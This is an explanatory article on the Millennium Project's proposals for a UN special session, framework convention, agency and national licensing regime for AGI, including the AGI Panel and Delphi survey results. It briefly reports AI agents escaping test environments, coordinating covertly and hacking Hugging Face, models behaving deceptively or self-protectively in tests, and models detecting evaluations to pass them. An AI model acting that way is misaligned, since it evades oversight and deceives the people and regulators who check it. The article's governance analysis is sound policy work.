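# The Millennium Project's proposals for a UN convention and agency on AGI

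## Who is making the proposals and how they reached the United Nations

The Millennium Project, a futures research think tank in Washington, D.C., wants the United Nations to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence across diverse cognitive tasks. It asks the UN General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI, a meeting on one subject outside the regular annual session. It hopes states will then negotiate a framework convention (a treaty that sets shared aims and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later protocols) and create a UN agency for AGI. Each government would also require a licence to develop or use AGI, and an international body would check that states and developers follow the rules.

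The think tank began in 1996 and works through more than 70 national and regional groups, which it calls Nodes. Jerome Glenn, an American futurist, co-founded it and is its chief executive. Most of the documents behind the proposals come from Glenn or groups that Glenn led. The proposals draw on a three-phase study. According to The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, researchers first collected the views of 55 AGI leaders on 22 questions. They then asked a larger group to rate possible rules and institutions, and five authors wrote scenarios of how AGI governance might turn out by 2035.

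### Three kinds of AI

Glenn divides AI into three kinds, and the case for a new treaty depends on this distinction. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) is software with a single purpose, such as recognising faces or predicting how proteins fold. AGI, as Glenn described it in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, solves novel problems much as people do. Humans set its goals, but it can search for information worldwide, phone and interview people, and rewrite its own code to keep becoming more intelligent. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AGI that has advanced to the point of setting its own goals, independently of human awareness or understanding. Glenn compared ANI running a city's infrastructure to the nervous system controlling breathing, and AGI to the mind.

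Glenn wrote that AGI might turn into ASI almost immediately, after years, or never. Because nobody could correct an ASI afterwards, Glenn emphasized what the paper calls the "initial conditions" of AGI, the properties that developers build in at the start, such as an off-switch that the system cannot disable. On this view, governance has to come before AGI because that is people's last chance to set terms.

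Glenn says existing rules cover only narrow AI (ANI). He says the same of the AI values or principles that the European Union, the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) and UNESCO had drawn up. He also includes the technical standards that international bodies were writing, among them a working group at the engineering association IEEE in which he has a vote. The Millennium Project adds that AGI has no international regime, unlike nuclear energy and civil aviation.

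How well this claim holds depends on what counts as AGI. Glenn put ChatGPT in a "gray area" between narrow and general AI, along with Gato, a Google DeepMind system that could do 604 tasks, and cautioned against confusing general-purpose AI with AGI. A rule for general-purpose models therefore does not count as a rule for AGI, however capable the models get. The EU's AI Act now places duties on the developers of such models, whether or not anyone calls the models AGI. No treaty names AGI, but the gap in regulation is narrower than the three-part scheme suggests.

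### How the definition of AGI moved

Glenn's paper stated that AGI did not exist. The expert panel Glenn later chaired worked from the same premise. Its terms of reference, drawn from a 2024 declaration, described AGI as something that "does not exist yet" but that many experts believed could arrive within one to five years. The terms acknowledged that no definition was universally accepted, but said most AGI experts would agree on a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on novel problems, which current AI could not do. David Wood, who contributed to the Millennium Project's scenarios and blogs as dw2, quoted the terms in *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025).

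By May 2026 the position had shifted. In slides for a briefing of former General Assembly presidents, Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, split AGI into three stages:

- **Early AGI** equals or surpasses human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks. By this definition, the slide notes, "some say we have achieved AGI".
- **Mid AGI** can rewrite its own code and improve itself recursively. Glenn thought this possible in two to five years and warned that, without regulation, people might be unable to turn it off.
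- **Later AGI** is the transition to an ASI beyond human control.

Four months later, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Test results also depend on the set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI must work out unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

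This is a problem for a treaty meant to govern a future technology. The panel's 2025 report defined AGI in nearly the same words that Glenn now uses for the early stage. If drafters adopt that definition, and Huang and Brockman are right, the treaty would cover products already on sale, and it would be too late to require a licence before their development. Drafters could instead choose the stricter definition, which includes self-improvement. The treaty would then still apply to a future technology, but inspectors would need access to companies' internal research, because a system could start to rewrite itself long before anyone released it.

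Timing is the other difficulty. In the earlier paper, Glenn estimated that states might need ten, twenty or more years to agree and ratify an AGI treaty, and argued for starting at once because some experts expected AGI within ten to twenty years. In 2026 Glenn estimated that mid AGI was two to five years away. If both estimates are right, a treaty made at the usual pace would come into force after the arrival of the systems it is meant to control.

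### From the OECD to the Council of Presidents

In 2021, Glenn presented the case to the OECD's Government Foresight Community, a network of officials who work on long-range planning. The paper on the three kinds of AI then went to the UN as a submission for the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital technology that UN members adopted in September 2024. Glenn seems to have adapted it from work for the European Commission, since several passages still contain suggestions for the Commission.

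On 22 August 2023 the think tank published the first phase of its study, which included the views of 55 experts, among them Sam Altman, Bill Gates and Elon Musk. In the press release, The Millennium Project's *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* (2023), Glenn called for a UN convention on AGI and a UN agency to enforce it. The experts' views came from interviews and "collected insights", and their inclusion does not mean that they endorsed a convention.

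The Millennium Project approached the UN more directly on 9 September 2024, when it joined the World Academy of Art and Science and the World Futures Studies Federation in sending an open letter to Philémon Yang, the incoming President of the General Assembly. The letter had 230 signatories from politics, business and academia, according to The Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024). The signatories warned that many unregulated versions of AGI could appear on the internet within the decade, and they asked Yang to convene a special session. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, added that building AGI before solving its governance "would be a fatal mistake for human civilization".

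Yang's predecessors gave the proposals an opening at the UN through the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA). Its members are former Presidents of the Assembly, who normally served one year each, and the sitting President is a member ex officio. Accounts differ on whether it began in 1992, 1996 or 1997. It later lapsed, and its members revived it in October 2022. It can advise the UN but cannot bind it or its member states. The Council met in New York on 21 September 2024, where Yang, in *PGA Remarks at Special UN Council of Presidents of the General Assembly* (2024), called the former Presidents' contributions invaluable and promised to work with them. Yang expressed hope that technologies would serve the common good but did not mention AI.

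Glenn addressed the Council in Seoul a few weeks later, at its invitation. Nine former Presidents took part, with Han Seung-soo of South Korea, who had presided over the Assembly's fifty-sixth session, as chair. They adopted the Seoul Declaration, most of which concerned wars and the state of the UN. The Peninsula's *UNCPGA expresses concern over increasing global conflicts* (2024) reported that they had decided to form a committee of experts to propose a global framework for regulating artificial intelligence. Glenn wrote in *Mini Trip Report Korea* (2024) that the group would write a statement on AGI for the Assembly's President, and that this would lead to a special session. The Council had asked Glenn to help shape the document.

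### The AGI Panel

The Council then asked Glenn to form and chair the panel. Its terms of reference told it to identify the risks and opportunities of AGI, to leave today's narrower systems aside, and to offer the General Assembly a framework and guidelines. It had nine members:

- Jerome Glenn (United States), chair
- Renan Araujo (Brazil)
- Yoshua Bengio (Canada), an AI researcher who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI
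- Joon Ho Kwak (Republic of Korea)
- Lan Xue (China)
- Stuart Russell (United Kingdom and United States)
- Jaan Tallinn (Estonia), a co-founder of Skype
- Mariana Todorova (Bulgaria), who chairs the Millennium Project's Bulgarian Node
- José Jaime Villalobos (Costa Rica), who leads work on a draft AI treaty at the Future of Life Institute

All nine served in a personal capacity, so Lan Xue's membership, for instance, does not indicate the Chinese government's position. Bengio and Russell are among the best-known researchers in the field and gave the panel scientific credibility. But the panel was hardly an independent judge of the Millennium Project's ideas, because its chair had been campaigning for a convention and an agency since at least 2023, Todorova belonged to the organisation, and Russell had publicly backed the open letter.

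The panel presented an interim report when the Council met in Bratislava on 8 and 9 April 2025. Fourteen former Presidents attended in person and two more joined online, a record according to TASR's *Council of Presidents of UN General Assembly Adopts Bratislava Declaration* (2025). The declaration they adopted had one paragraph on AGI, among long passages on Gaza, Ukraine and the choice of the next Secretary-General. Slovakia's mission had the declaration circulated as an Assembly document, attached to Galbavy's (2025) *Letter dated 22 April 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i*. The Council welcomed the interim report, asked the panel to finish it and wanted Han to send it to the Assembly's President "for consideration and further action". The only special session the Council supported in Bratislava was one for the UN's eightieth anniversary, not one on AGI.

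The final report, *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, became public on 28 May 2025. According to the Dutch edition, UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)*, all the members believed that developers might well build AGI within the decade. They argued that most of today's risks come from people misusing AI, whereas AGI could form and carry out catastrophic plans by itself. They said the consequences of doing nothing included an irreversible loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction, extreme concentration of power and the loss of benefits to humanity. Their recommendations, which included a convention and a feasibility study for an agency, were for the Assembly to consider at a session on AGI.

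### Why "the UN" did not issue the warning

Nine individuals wrote the report for a council of former office-holders, whose chairman had appointed them, and the Council then passed it to the Assembly's President. No UN organ had voted on the report or adopted it, but some news outlets wrongly credited it to the United Nations, including NDTV in *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* and Oneindia in *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action*.

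UN members had already argued over the Council's standing in 2009, when Saint Lucia, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine proposed making it an observer in the General Assembly. The American delegate objected that the Council was not an intergovernmental organisation and that admitting it would open the way for any prominent think tank, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Debates Texts on Observer Status for Council of Presidents* (2009). China's delegate noted that it consisted of individuals. Ghana's delegate found the name contradictory because it refers to "Presidents" rather than former presidents. The sponsors withdrew the proposal five days later, according to the United Nations' *Observer status in the General Assembly for the Council of Presidents*. More than fifteen years later, in Bratislava, the Council still hoped for observer status.

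The Millennium Project's own announcement, *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), made it easy to misattribute the panel to the UN itself, because it credited "the UN Council of Presidents of the General Assembly".

### After the report

In September 2025 the campaign moved to New York, where it included briefings at UN side events and a dinner with the President of the General Assembly. By November the report was available in nine languages, with the Nodes providing several of the translations. In March 2026 the Club of Rome, the think tank that commissioned *The Limits to Growth*, issued an open letter calling for a special session on AGI, which Fucsko assessed in *A Necessary Precaution* (2026).

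Glenn briefed the Council of Presidents again in May 2026. The last slide lists items for discussion, starting with "More Club of Rome letters?" and then a request by member states for a special session. Such a session was the panel's first demand, and governments had still not taken it up a year after the report came out.

The finished three-phase study, *Future AI–AGI: Issues, Governance, Scenarios*, followed in August 2026. In an interview recorded that July, Glenn spoke of progress toward a UN-brokered agreement on AI and of "quiet moves" toward a deal between the United States and China. Mara Di Berardo, the Millennium Project's communications director, reported his remarks in *Navigating the AGI transition and the rise of the Synthetic Society* (2026). In October the project's deputy director, Ibon Zugasti, presented the study online to a conference at the Higher School of Economics,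 a Russian university. Di Berardo's *Insights on AGI at the XVI HSE International Academic Conference* (2026) covers the event.

Most recently, on 2 December 2026, Di Berardo announced in *AI/AGI Diplomacy and Great Power Rivalry* (2026) that Glenn would join a panel at the Global Future Forum in Bangkok two days later. The panel was to discuss what AGI diplomacy and great-power rivalry mean for the region. The South Asia Foresight Network, which is part of the Millennium Project, was one of the forum's four organisers.

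## The General Assembly session and the framework convention

In its report for UNCPGA, the AGI Panel argued that a General Assembly session was urgent because governments and companies could build many forms of AGI before the end of the decade, while states would need years to set up national and international rules. The panel wrote that companies have a responsibility to make the technology safer, but that the race to reach AGI first pushes them to put all their effort into capabilities. Competition also leads countries to put speed ahead of security. Rules would therefore have to cover every competitor. The panel wanted all nations represented in making them, and thought that only the UN was currently in a position to arrange this.

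The panel named six outcomes that states should act to prevent: irreversible loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks on critical systems such as energy grids and hospitals, concentrated power, lost benefits, and existential risks, including AGI that develops its own goals and tries to overpower people. The panel thought that AGI-controlled swarms of lethal autonomous weapons could count as weapons of mass destruction, and that disputes over AGI could escalate into war.

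The panel based its argument about the risk of losing control partly on tests in which existing models had shown deceptive and self-preserving behaviour, but such tests put models in artificial situations. An incident in July 2026 provided stronger evidence. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform.

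Leading developers have also moved closer to the panel's view of competition. The Future of Life Institute's *What does global governance of AI look like?* reported that Anthropic wanted the option to slow or pause frontier development. Days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki proposed an international body with the authority to slow that development.

The claim that only the UN can govern AGI is harder to defend. Universal membership matters for sharing the benefits of AGI and stopping developers from moving to a country without rules. It matters less for slowing the race to build AGI, because a handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the most advanced systems. An agreement between those two governments could restrain most of the race. The panel did not compare a UN process with a smaller agreement of this kind.

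### Who can call a special session

The Assembly held special sessions on drugs in 2016, COVID-19 in 2020 and corruption in 2021. Under Article 20 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General calls a special session at the request of the Security Council or of a majority of member states (97 of 193). Under the Assembly's rules of procedure, a single government can start the process by sending a request to the Secretary-General, who then gives the other members thirty days to say whether they agree.

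The open letter of September 2024 asked Philémon Yang, then President of the General Assembly, to convene a special session, but the President cannot do so alone. A President can raise a subject with delegations, hold informal debates and circulate a report, so a letter to the President's office helps only if it eventually persuades governments to act. The campaign has since turned to governments. Glenn (2025), in *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, urged people to write to their own presidents and foreign ministers, and Glenn proposed in slides from May 2026 that member states request the session.

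A high-level meeting would be easier to get. The Assembly can set one up with an ordinary resolution. It takes place during the regular session, usually lasts a day, and brings together heads of government or ministers to discuss one subject, as the meetings on antimicrobial resistance did in 2016 and 2024. Both kinds of meeting normally end in a non-binding political declaration, so a special session mainly offers more time and prominence. The panel's wording could fit either, since it asked in one place for a special Assembly and in another for a session specifically on AGI.

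States can start work on a treaty without either kind of meeting. The Assembly launched the climate talks of the 1990s, for example, with a resolution in its regular session. The panel wanted a session on AGI to draw leaders' attention to the subject. It wrote that they urgently needed to understand the benefits and risks of future AGI, as opposed to today's AI.

Part of that case has weakened. The Center on International Cooperation noted that speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, whereas only five delegations had raised it four years earlier. The panel had also argued that a session would fulfil states' promise to begin a global dialogue on AI governance, which they made in the Pact for the Future, a UN agreement of September 2024. The UN has since begun that dialogue separately, so governments can consider the promise kept.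 The remaining argument for a session is that it would set aside time specifically for AGI.

### The agenda and the observatory

The panel gave the session four items to consider:

- a Global AGI Observatory
- an international system of best practices and certification for secure and trustworthy AGI
- a UN framework convention on AGI
- a feasibility study on a UN agency for AGI

The observatory would track research and development relevant to AGI and give member states early warnings about AI security. The panel wanted it to draw on the UN Scientific Panel on AI and UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, which governments use to judge how prepared their countries are for AI.

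Neither UNESCO's tool, which examines countries rather than models, nor the Scientific Panel, which assesses existing evidence, would reveal much about unreleased systems. Yet the events that most need a warning, such as a model starting to improve its own code, would probably happen inside a company first, and the panel proposed no duty to report them to the observatory. The Hugging Face case suggests how slow the present arrangements are. The agents hacked the platform in July, and the Scientific Panel published its account in September.

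An observatory without access to companies could still chart general trends, but others have begun that work too. In November 2025, Glenn pointed to the OECD's plan for indicators of progress towards AGI.

### Where the convention idea comes from

The panel described the convention in a single paragraph. For the idea, it cited a much fuller proposal, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank.

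Cass-Beggs and colleagues favoured a framework convention because states can sign one before settling the details and then negotiate the most urgent protocols first. A regular meeting of the member states, called a Conference of the Parties, would guide those talks. They wanted the convention to share the benefits of AI, reduce its global risks and give the wider world a say in decisions that a few companies now make. They put public safety first among nine possible protocols, arguing that a catastrophe might be only a few years away and that every state has an interest in avoiding one.

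The safety protocol could sort AI systems into four tiers:

| Risk to global public safety | What the protocol would require |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restrictions |
| Manageable | A licence for developers and users, under common global standards |
| Tolerable | Development and use only in an international joint laboratory |
| Unacceptable | No development anywhere until adequate safety and control methods exist |

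Politicians would decide how much risk to accept, and scientists would estimate how much risk a given system poses. Cass-Beggs and colleagues compared this to nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage at a plant to stay below one in 10,000 a year. Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI system that precisely, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledged that the methods are in their infancy. They proposed that regulators use the most cautious reasonable estimate when scientists disagree, which would also give developers a reason to improve the science.

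The AGI Panel kept the sliding scale. In the English text that dw2 reproduced, its convention would range from standards and licensing to joint research facilities for higher-risk AGI, and would include "red lines or tripwires on AGI development". A red line is something that nobody may build or allow, while a tripwire is a capability that triggers extra safeguards once a system reaches it.

The panel did not specify where the lines should lie, but the Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* lists some that leading American and Chinese scientists agree on: autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, deception, cyberattacks and help with weapons development. The panel says many frontier models already behave deceptively, so negotiators would have to decide how much deception, and in what circumstances, counts as a breach.

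The panel also departed from the CIGI proposal in ways that would make a treaty harder to conclude. CIGI's tiers apply to any AI system according to its risk, whereas a convention limited to AGI would require inspectors to decide whether a system is AGI. Cass-Beggs and colleagues left the tiers to a protocol, and suggested postponing most new institutions in the same way so that states could agree quickly on the convention itself. The panel wanted the convention to define the tiers, which would make it stronger from the start but require states to settle the most disputed questions before signing.

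José Jaime Villalobos, the panel member who works on treaties, had already argued for putting some firm duties in a framework convention. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) recommended a hybrid convention with a wide scope and specific obligations only on issues where states already broadly agree. Limiting the obligations this way avoids delay, but governments do not yet broadly agree on risk tiers for AGI or on a ban.

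### From a committee of the willing to a draft treaty

The scope of the proposed treaty has changed twice. In the open letter of 2024, The Millennium Project and its partners wanted the Assembly to create a "committee of the willing", apparently a group of volunteer states, to draft a single convention on AI, with one section on narrow AI and another on AGI. The 2025 report called for a convention on AGI but did not specify who would write it. In May 2026, Glenn pointed the Council of Presidents to a "Draft UN Treaty on AI and AGI", on which Villalobos was leading work at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. The slides still included the committee of the willing, but its task was now to produce a feasibility study for an agency.

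If one treaty covers both narrow AI and AGI, a developer cannot escape every duty by denying that its product is AGI, because a disputed system falls under one section or the other. But the treaty would take longer to negotiate, because governments would also have to agree on rules for the AI that their companies already sell.

Villalobos has worked on the legal design for some time. In July 2024 the Future of Life Institute published details of a $15,000 grant for *International Treaty on the Prohibition of Misaligned Artificial General Intelligence* (2024). Villalobos, then based at the Institute for Law & AI, planned to compare existing bans and limits in areas from nuclear weapons to greenhouse gas emissions, look for gaps in the law on AGI, and recommend how a treaty could fill them.

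Villalobos is also the contact for the institute's page on global governance, which divides an international regime into seven building blocks: red lines, safety standards, technical cooperation, emergency response, benefit sharing, compliance mechanisms and institutions. When the Future of Life Institute compared existing initiatives, it found none that covered emergency response or compliance.

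No full text of the draft treaty appears to be public as of early December 2026. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute released an AI Treaty Builder, an interactive tool for assembling the components of an agreement. It helps users explore options, but diplomats cannot negotiate from it as they could from draft articles.

The institute is also pursuing faster routes. In *Statement*, its president, Aguirre (2026), responded to that September's UN debates by urging every country to act immediately through licensing, liability for companies and executives, and a halt to recursive self-improvement, but did not call for a treaty.

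### Three years against the climate record

In November 2025 Glenn said, "We should get all this done in three years." He was referring to national licensing systems and an Assembly session leading to an international AGI agency. The convention was one of the items the session was to agree on. Quoting the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, Glenn said that this may be impossible "but we have to try".

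Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite the UN's climate convention as an example of the kind of treaty they have in mind. Its history gives an idea of how long such treaties usually take. The last column of the table shows the dates for a negotiation that starts in December 2026 and follows the same intervals.

| Step | Climate treaties | Time since start | AGI at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly sets up a negotiating committee | December 1990 | – | December 2026 |
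| Talks begin | February 1991 | 2 months | February 2027 |
| States adopt the convention | May 1992 | 17 months | May 2028 |
| Convention enters into force | March 1994 | 3 years 3 months | March 2030 |
| States adopt the first protocol (Kyoto) | December 1997 | 7 years | December 2033 |
| Protocol enters into force | February 2005 | 14 years 2 months | February 2041 |

At this pace, states would adopt a convention about six months before Glenn's deadline of November 2028, but it would take effect more than a year after that deadline. The timing of a protocol matters more, because the climate convention contained no binding limits on emissions, and industrialised countries first accepted such limits in the Kyoto Protocol. If negotiators left licensing, joint laboratories and red lines to a protocol, as CIGI suggested, the rules that restrain developers would arrive in the 2040s. These estimates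 are also optimistic for the AGI proposal, because the Assembly has not set up a negotiating committee.

States have concluded other treaties faster. They adopted the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in March 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and the protocol took effect in January 1989. The ozone negotiators had advantages that AGI negotiators would lack: relatively few firms made the ozone-depleting chemicals, those firms could develop substitutes, and the United States backed controls.

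Autonomous weapons are closer to AGI in subject, but negotiations on them have a worse record. States began discussing them in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where they decide by consensus. At a New York forum in September 2026, ministers and UN officials called for talks on a binding instrument to begin that November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026). By 21 November the institute had given up on the Convention as a venue, writing in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) that "we must take the issue elsewhere".

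### Starting with a few willing states

Supporters of a convention can reply that it need not wait for every country. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggested that a core group could adopt the safety protocol first and others could join later. Negotiators could write the convention and the protocol at the same time and set a low threshold for entry into force. The climate convention needed 50 ratifications, while the Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by countries that accounted for 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. A dozen governments negotiating a modest text might well finish within three years.

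The Council of Europe has shown that states can agree quickly on a light framework. It adopted a convention on AI and human rights in May 2024, about two years after its drafting committee began work. But Cass-Beggs and colleagues pointed out that each country can decide how far to apply that convention to the private sector. Private companies are the main developers of frontier AI, so an AGI convention with the same option could fail to cover the organisations it was meant to control.

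Starting with a small group also does not solve the problem of leading AI powers that stay out. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in September 2026, and a core group without the United States would have no authority over most of the leading laboratories. The Kyoto Protocol went ahead without the United States, then the largest emitter, and the members' own cuts still did some good. With AGI, members could obey every rule and still be harmed by one uncontrollable system built elsewhere. For this reason, Cass-Beggs and colleagues wanted the protocol to apply universally eventually. If capabilities advance faster than methods of control, they wrote, the regime would need to deny non-members the computing power to build dangerous models. Members could hardly do this if non-members owned most of that computing power.

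The members would still control access to their own markets. Aguirre urged countries to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements, and exclusion by a group of large economies could be expensive for a company. This would put pressure on companies that want to sell their models abroad, but it would have much less effect on a model that a company keeps for its own research or supplies only to its own government.

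## National licensing, international verification and the UN agency

The Millennium Project proposes that governments handle most of the daily control of AGI through national licensing, with a UN agency checking their systems. The project developed this design through two consultations in 2023.

A steering committee wrote the 22 questions and chose the 55 experts and public figures for the first consultation, The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023). According to slides by The Millennium Project (2023), the researchers interviewed about 25 of them and documented the views of another 30. They took Sam Altman's views from YouTube and OpenAI's blog. The 55 include the chief executives of Google and OpenAI and a PhD student, and six are anonymous. One answer on preventing an arms race came from ChatGPT, which is not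 among the 55. The Future of Life Institute, which now leads work on a draft treaty, helped pay for the study.

Participants chose which questions to answer, so the results are a collection of arguments rather than a poll. Participants disagreed sharply on enforcement. An anonymous respondent retired from the OECD thought the world might need the right to invade a country that was building a doomsday system. Ben Goertzel, whose company SingularityNET works on decentralised AI, did not see how governments could control AGI without fascism. Yudong Yang of Alibaba's research institute proposed a more conventional mix of audits, certificates, inspections and fines.

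### Who took part in the larger survey

The second consultation was a Real-Time Delphi, an online survey in which participants see one another's answers and reasons and can revise their own until the survey closes. It ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. According to The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), 338 people from 65 countries signed in and 229 of them answered at least one question.

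Later accounts give other totals. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) gives 335 people from 65 countries, evidently the number who signed in. Di Berardo's *Why AGI Should be A Top Priority for the World* (2025) gives 299 experts from 47 countries. The 2024 report's list of participants also covers 47 countries, so Di Berardo probably meant the people who answered and wrote 299 by mistake for 229. The respondents considered 41 possible rules, which Glenn apparently rounded to 40.

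Between 179 and 190 people rated each governance model. The project did not publish a count for each rule, but it recorded 2,109 answers to 12 questions, an average of about 176 per question.

The project's Nodes and other contacts recruited the participants, who included Glenn, Di Berardo and other members of the organisation. About 39% came from Europe and 3% from Africa. A survey like this is a good way to collect objections, and it shows which ideas appeal to people in and around the project, but it cannot show what AI researchers or governments in general think.

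### More support for off-switches than for licences

Participants scored each rule out of 10, and The Millennium Project published the share who gave it a 9 or 10. These are the results for an off-switch and for the main parts of the licensing system:

| Proposed rule | Share giving 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable a human-controlled off-switch | 75% |
| People and automatic systems can turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules | 70% |
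| The developer proves safety before the UN certifies a national licence | 57% |
| Authorised third parties make unannounced inspections | 47% |
| The UN agency can examine an AGI's code at random | 40% |
| Countries have national licensing procedures | 39% |
| Authorities can cut off chips and electricity to serious repeat offenders | 38% |
| Software inside each AGI audits it continuously | 29% |

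National licensing, which Glenn now puts at the centre of the campaign, did much worse in the survey than the off-switch. A participant who gave it an 8 counts the same as one who gave it a 1, so the result does not mean that 61% opposed it. The survey also had no question on whether a UN agency should certify national licensing. Its questions assumed that arrangement and covered what it should include.

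### The five governance models

Participants also judged how effective five models of global governance would be. The percentages here come from the published counts. The project's summary gives 51% and 47% for the top two models because those totals were added from rounded figures.

| Model | High or very high | Low or very low | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, businesses, academics and NGOs, working with narrow AI systems | 50% | 20% | 179 |
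| A UN AGI agency that leaves some tasks to other international bodies | 46% | 24% | 184 |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 25% | 187 |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few computing centres under international supervision | 42% | 36% | 180 |
| A UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 26% | 190 |

In the top-rated model, each narrow AI system would handle a particular governance task and continually report to people in the international body and in national agencies. This model won a majority by one rating, 90 of 179. It finished nine percentage points ahead of the lowest-rated model, and even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about seven points. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

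Glenn had also favoured a version of the winning idea before the survey began. The Phase 1 report lists models from Glenn's earlier paper, including a decentralised "TransInstitution", the project's word for a body that mixes governments with other groups. Glenn thought this model could be the most effective but the hardest to set up.

Decentralised AGI scored almost as well as a UN agency, which is awkward for the campaign because a licensing system needs an identifiable developer to license. Participants rated each model separately, so some may have liked both. The Millennium Project credited the idea of supervised computing centres to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. These centres would probably be the easiest to inspect, but they received the most low ratings.

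### How a developer would get a licence

In its June 2024 briefing *AGI Background*, The Millennium Project called for draft legislation to authorise a national licensing system. An American company that wanted to build an AGI would presumably apply to a federal agency, but the briefing does not name one.

It is also unclear when the company would have to apply. Glenn wants licences to cover development and use, which suggests the company needs one before it starts training. But it must prove its system is safe before it gets the licence, and it cannot test a system it has not built. Regulators could solve this by issuing permits in stages. One Delphi participant recommended the approach used for medicines, in which companies first run trials under strict conditions, then sell the product under continuous monitoring, and can lose the licence if it causes harm.

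The company would next have to pass safety tests, for which the project set no pass mark. Under the briefing's plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, would prepare the simulations. Under the 2023 proposals, these would test whether an AGI is aligned with the AI values of bodies such as UNESCO and the OECD, and with the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. A Delphi participant objected that Asimov invented the laws as a plot device and repeatedly showed how they fail.

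A more serious weakness of simulation is that a system that detects it could behave well until it is licensed and differently afterwards. In the 2026 slides, Glenn cited a finding that Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 often detects when it is being evaluated for alignment.

If the company passes, its government grants the licence and the UN agency becomes involved. In some places, the Millennium Project says the agency would certify a country's licensing procedures, which would mean reviewing perhaps a few dozen national systems. In others, it says the agency would certify the licence itself, after the developer has proved that its system is safe. Certifying licences would give the agency a veto over individual products, which governments with leading AI companies would find much harder to accept.

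Once the AGI is in use, built-in software would audit it continuously and pause it if it did something unexpected. Users would keep a log, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators could reconstruct a decision. Goertzel considered continuous auditing a manageable technical problem and said a company of his was working on it. Delphi participants were less confident. Some warned that an attacker could trigger the off-switch or that a sudden shutdown could be destructive, and one suggested switching off individual modules instead. Because the project defines AGI partly by its ability to edit its own code, developers would also have to prevent the AGI from changing the audit software inside it.

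For the international check, the UN agency would have random access to the company's code and would protect the company's trade secrets. A participant thought some countries would refuse this, and proposed that national agencies inspect the code and report to the UN.

The penalties are the least developed part of the proposals. An AGI that breaks its rules would shut down automatically, and serious repeat offenders could lose access to chips and electricity. The project also wants national liability laws for AGI. It does not say what would happen after a first offence, how a company could appeal, or what the agency could do if a government protected the offender.

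The survey's licensing questions covered only nonmilitary AGI, so an army that built its own system would fall outside the licensing rules. One participant expected AGI to emerge first from unregulated military research.

### Model laws and voluntary audits

To get national laws passed, Glenn has turned to the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organisation of national parliaments. According to Glenn, the IPU and 70 parliamentary delegations agreed in September 2023 to cooperate on AGI regulations. In May 2026 Glenn proposed that the IPU form a committee with AGI experts to write generic licensing legislation.

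A model law is one of the campaign's more practical ideas because parliaments could adopt it without waiting for a treaty, and similar laws across countries would give developers less reason to move to a lenient one. But the IPU cannot make parliaments adopt it, and the law would matter most in the United States and China.

The United States is relying on voluntary commitments rather than national licensing. The White House said on 3 December 2026 that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements commitments signed with President Trump in September. Under national licensing, a company that failed its audit could not legally continue.

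### The missing text on certification

The AGI Panel also recommended an international system of best practices and certification but did not explain it in its English report. In the text that dw2 reproduced, the only sentence under that heading is a general one about the need for robust governance structures, repeated from earlier in the report. The Dutch edition, The Millennium Project's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie*, has the same repetition.

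This looks like an editing mistake. The Portuguese edition, The Millennium Project's *Governança da Transição para a Inteligência Artificial Geral* (2025), has a different paragraph there, and Glenn's slides have nearly the same paragraph in English. The system it describes would identify best practices and certify the security, development and use of AGI. It would verify that an AGI shares human values, stays under control and does not deceive people, and that its developers built it securely.

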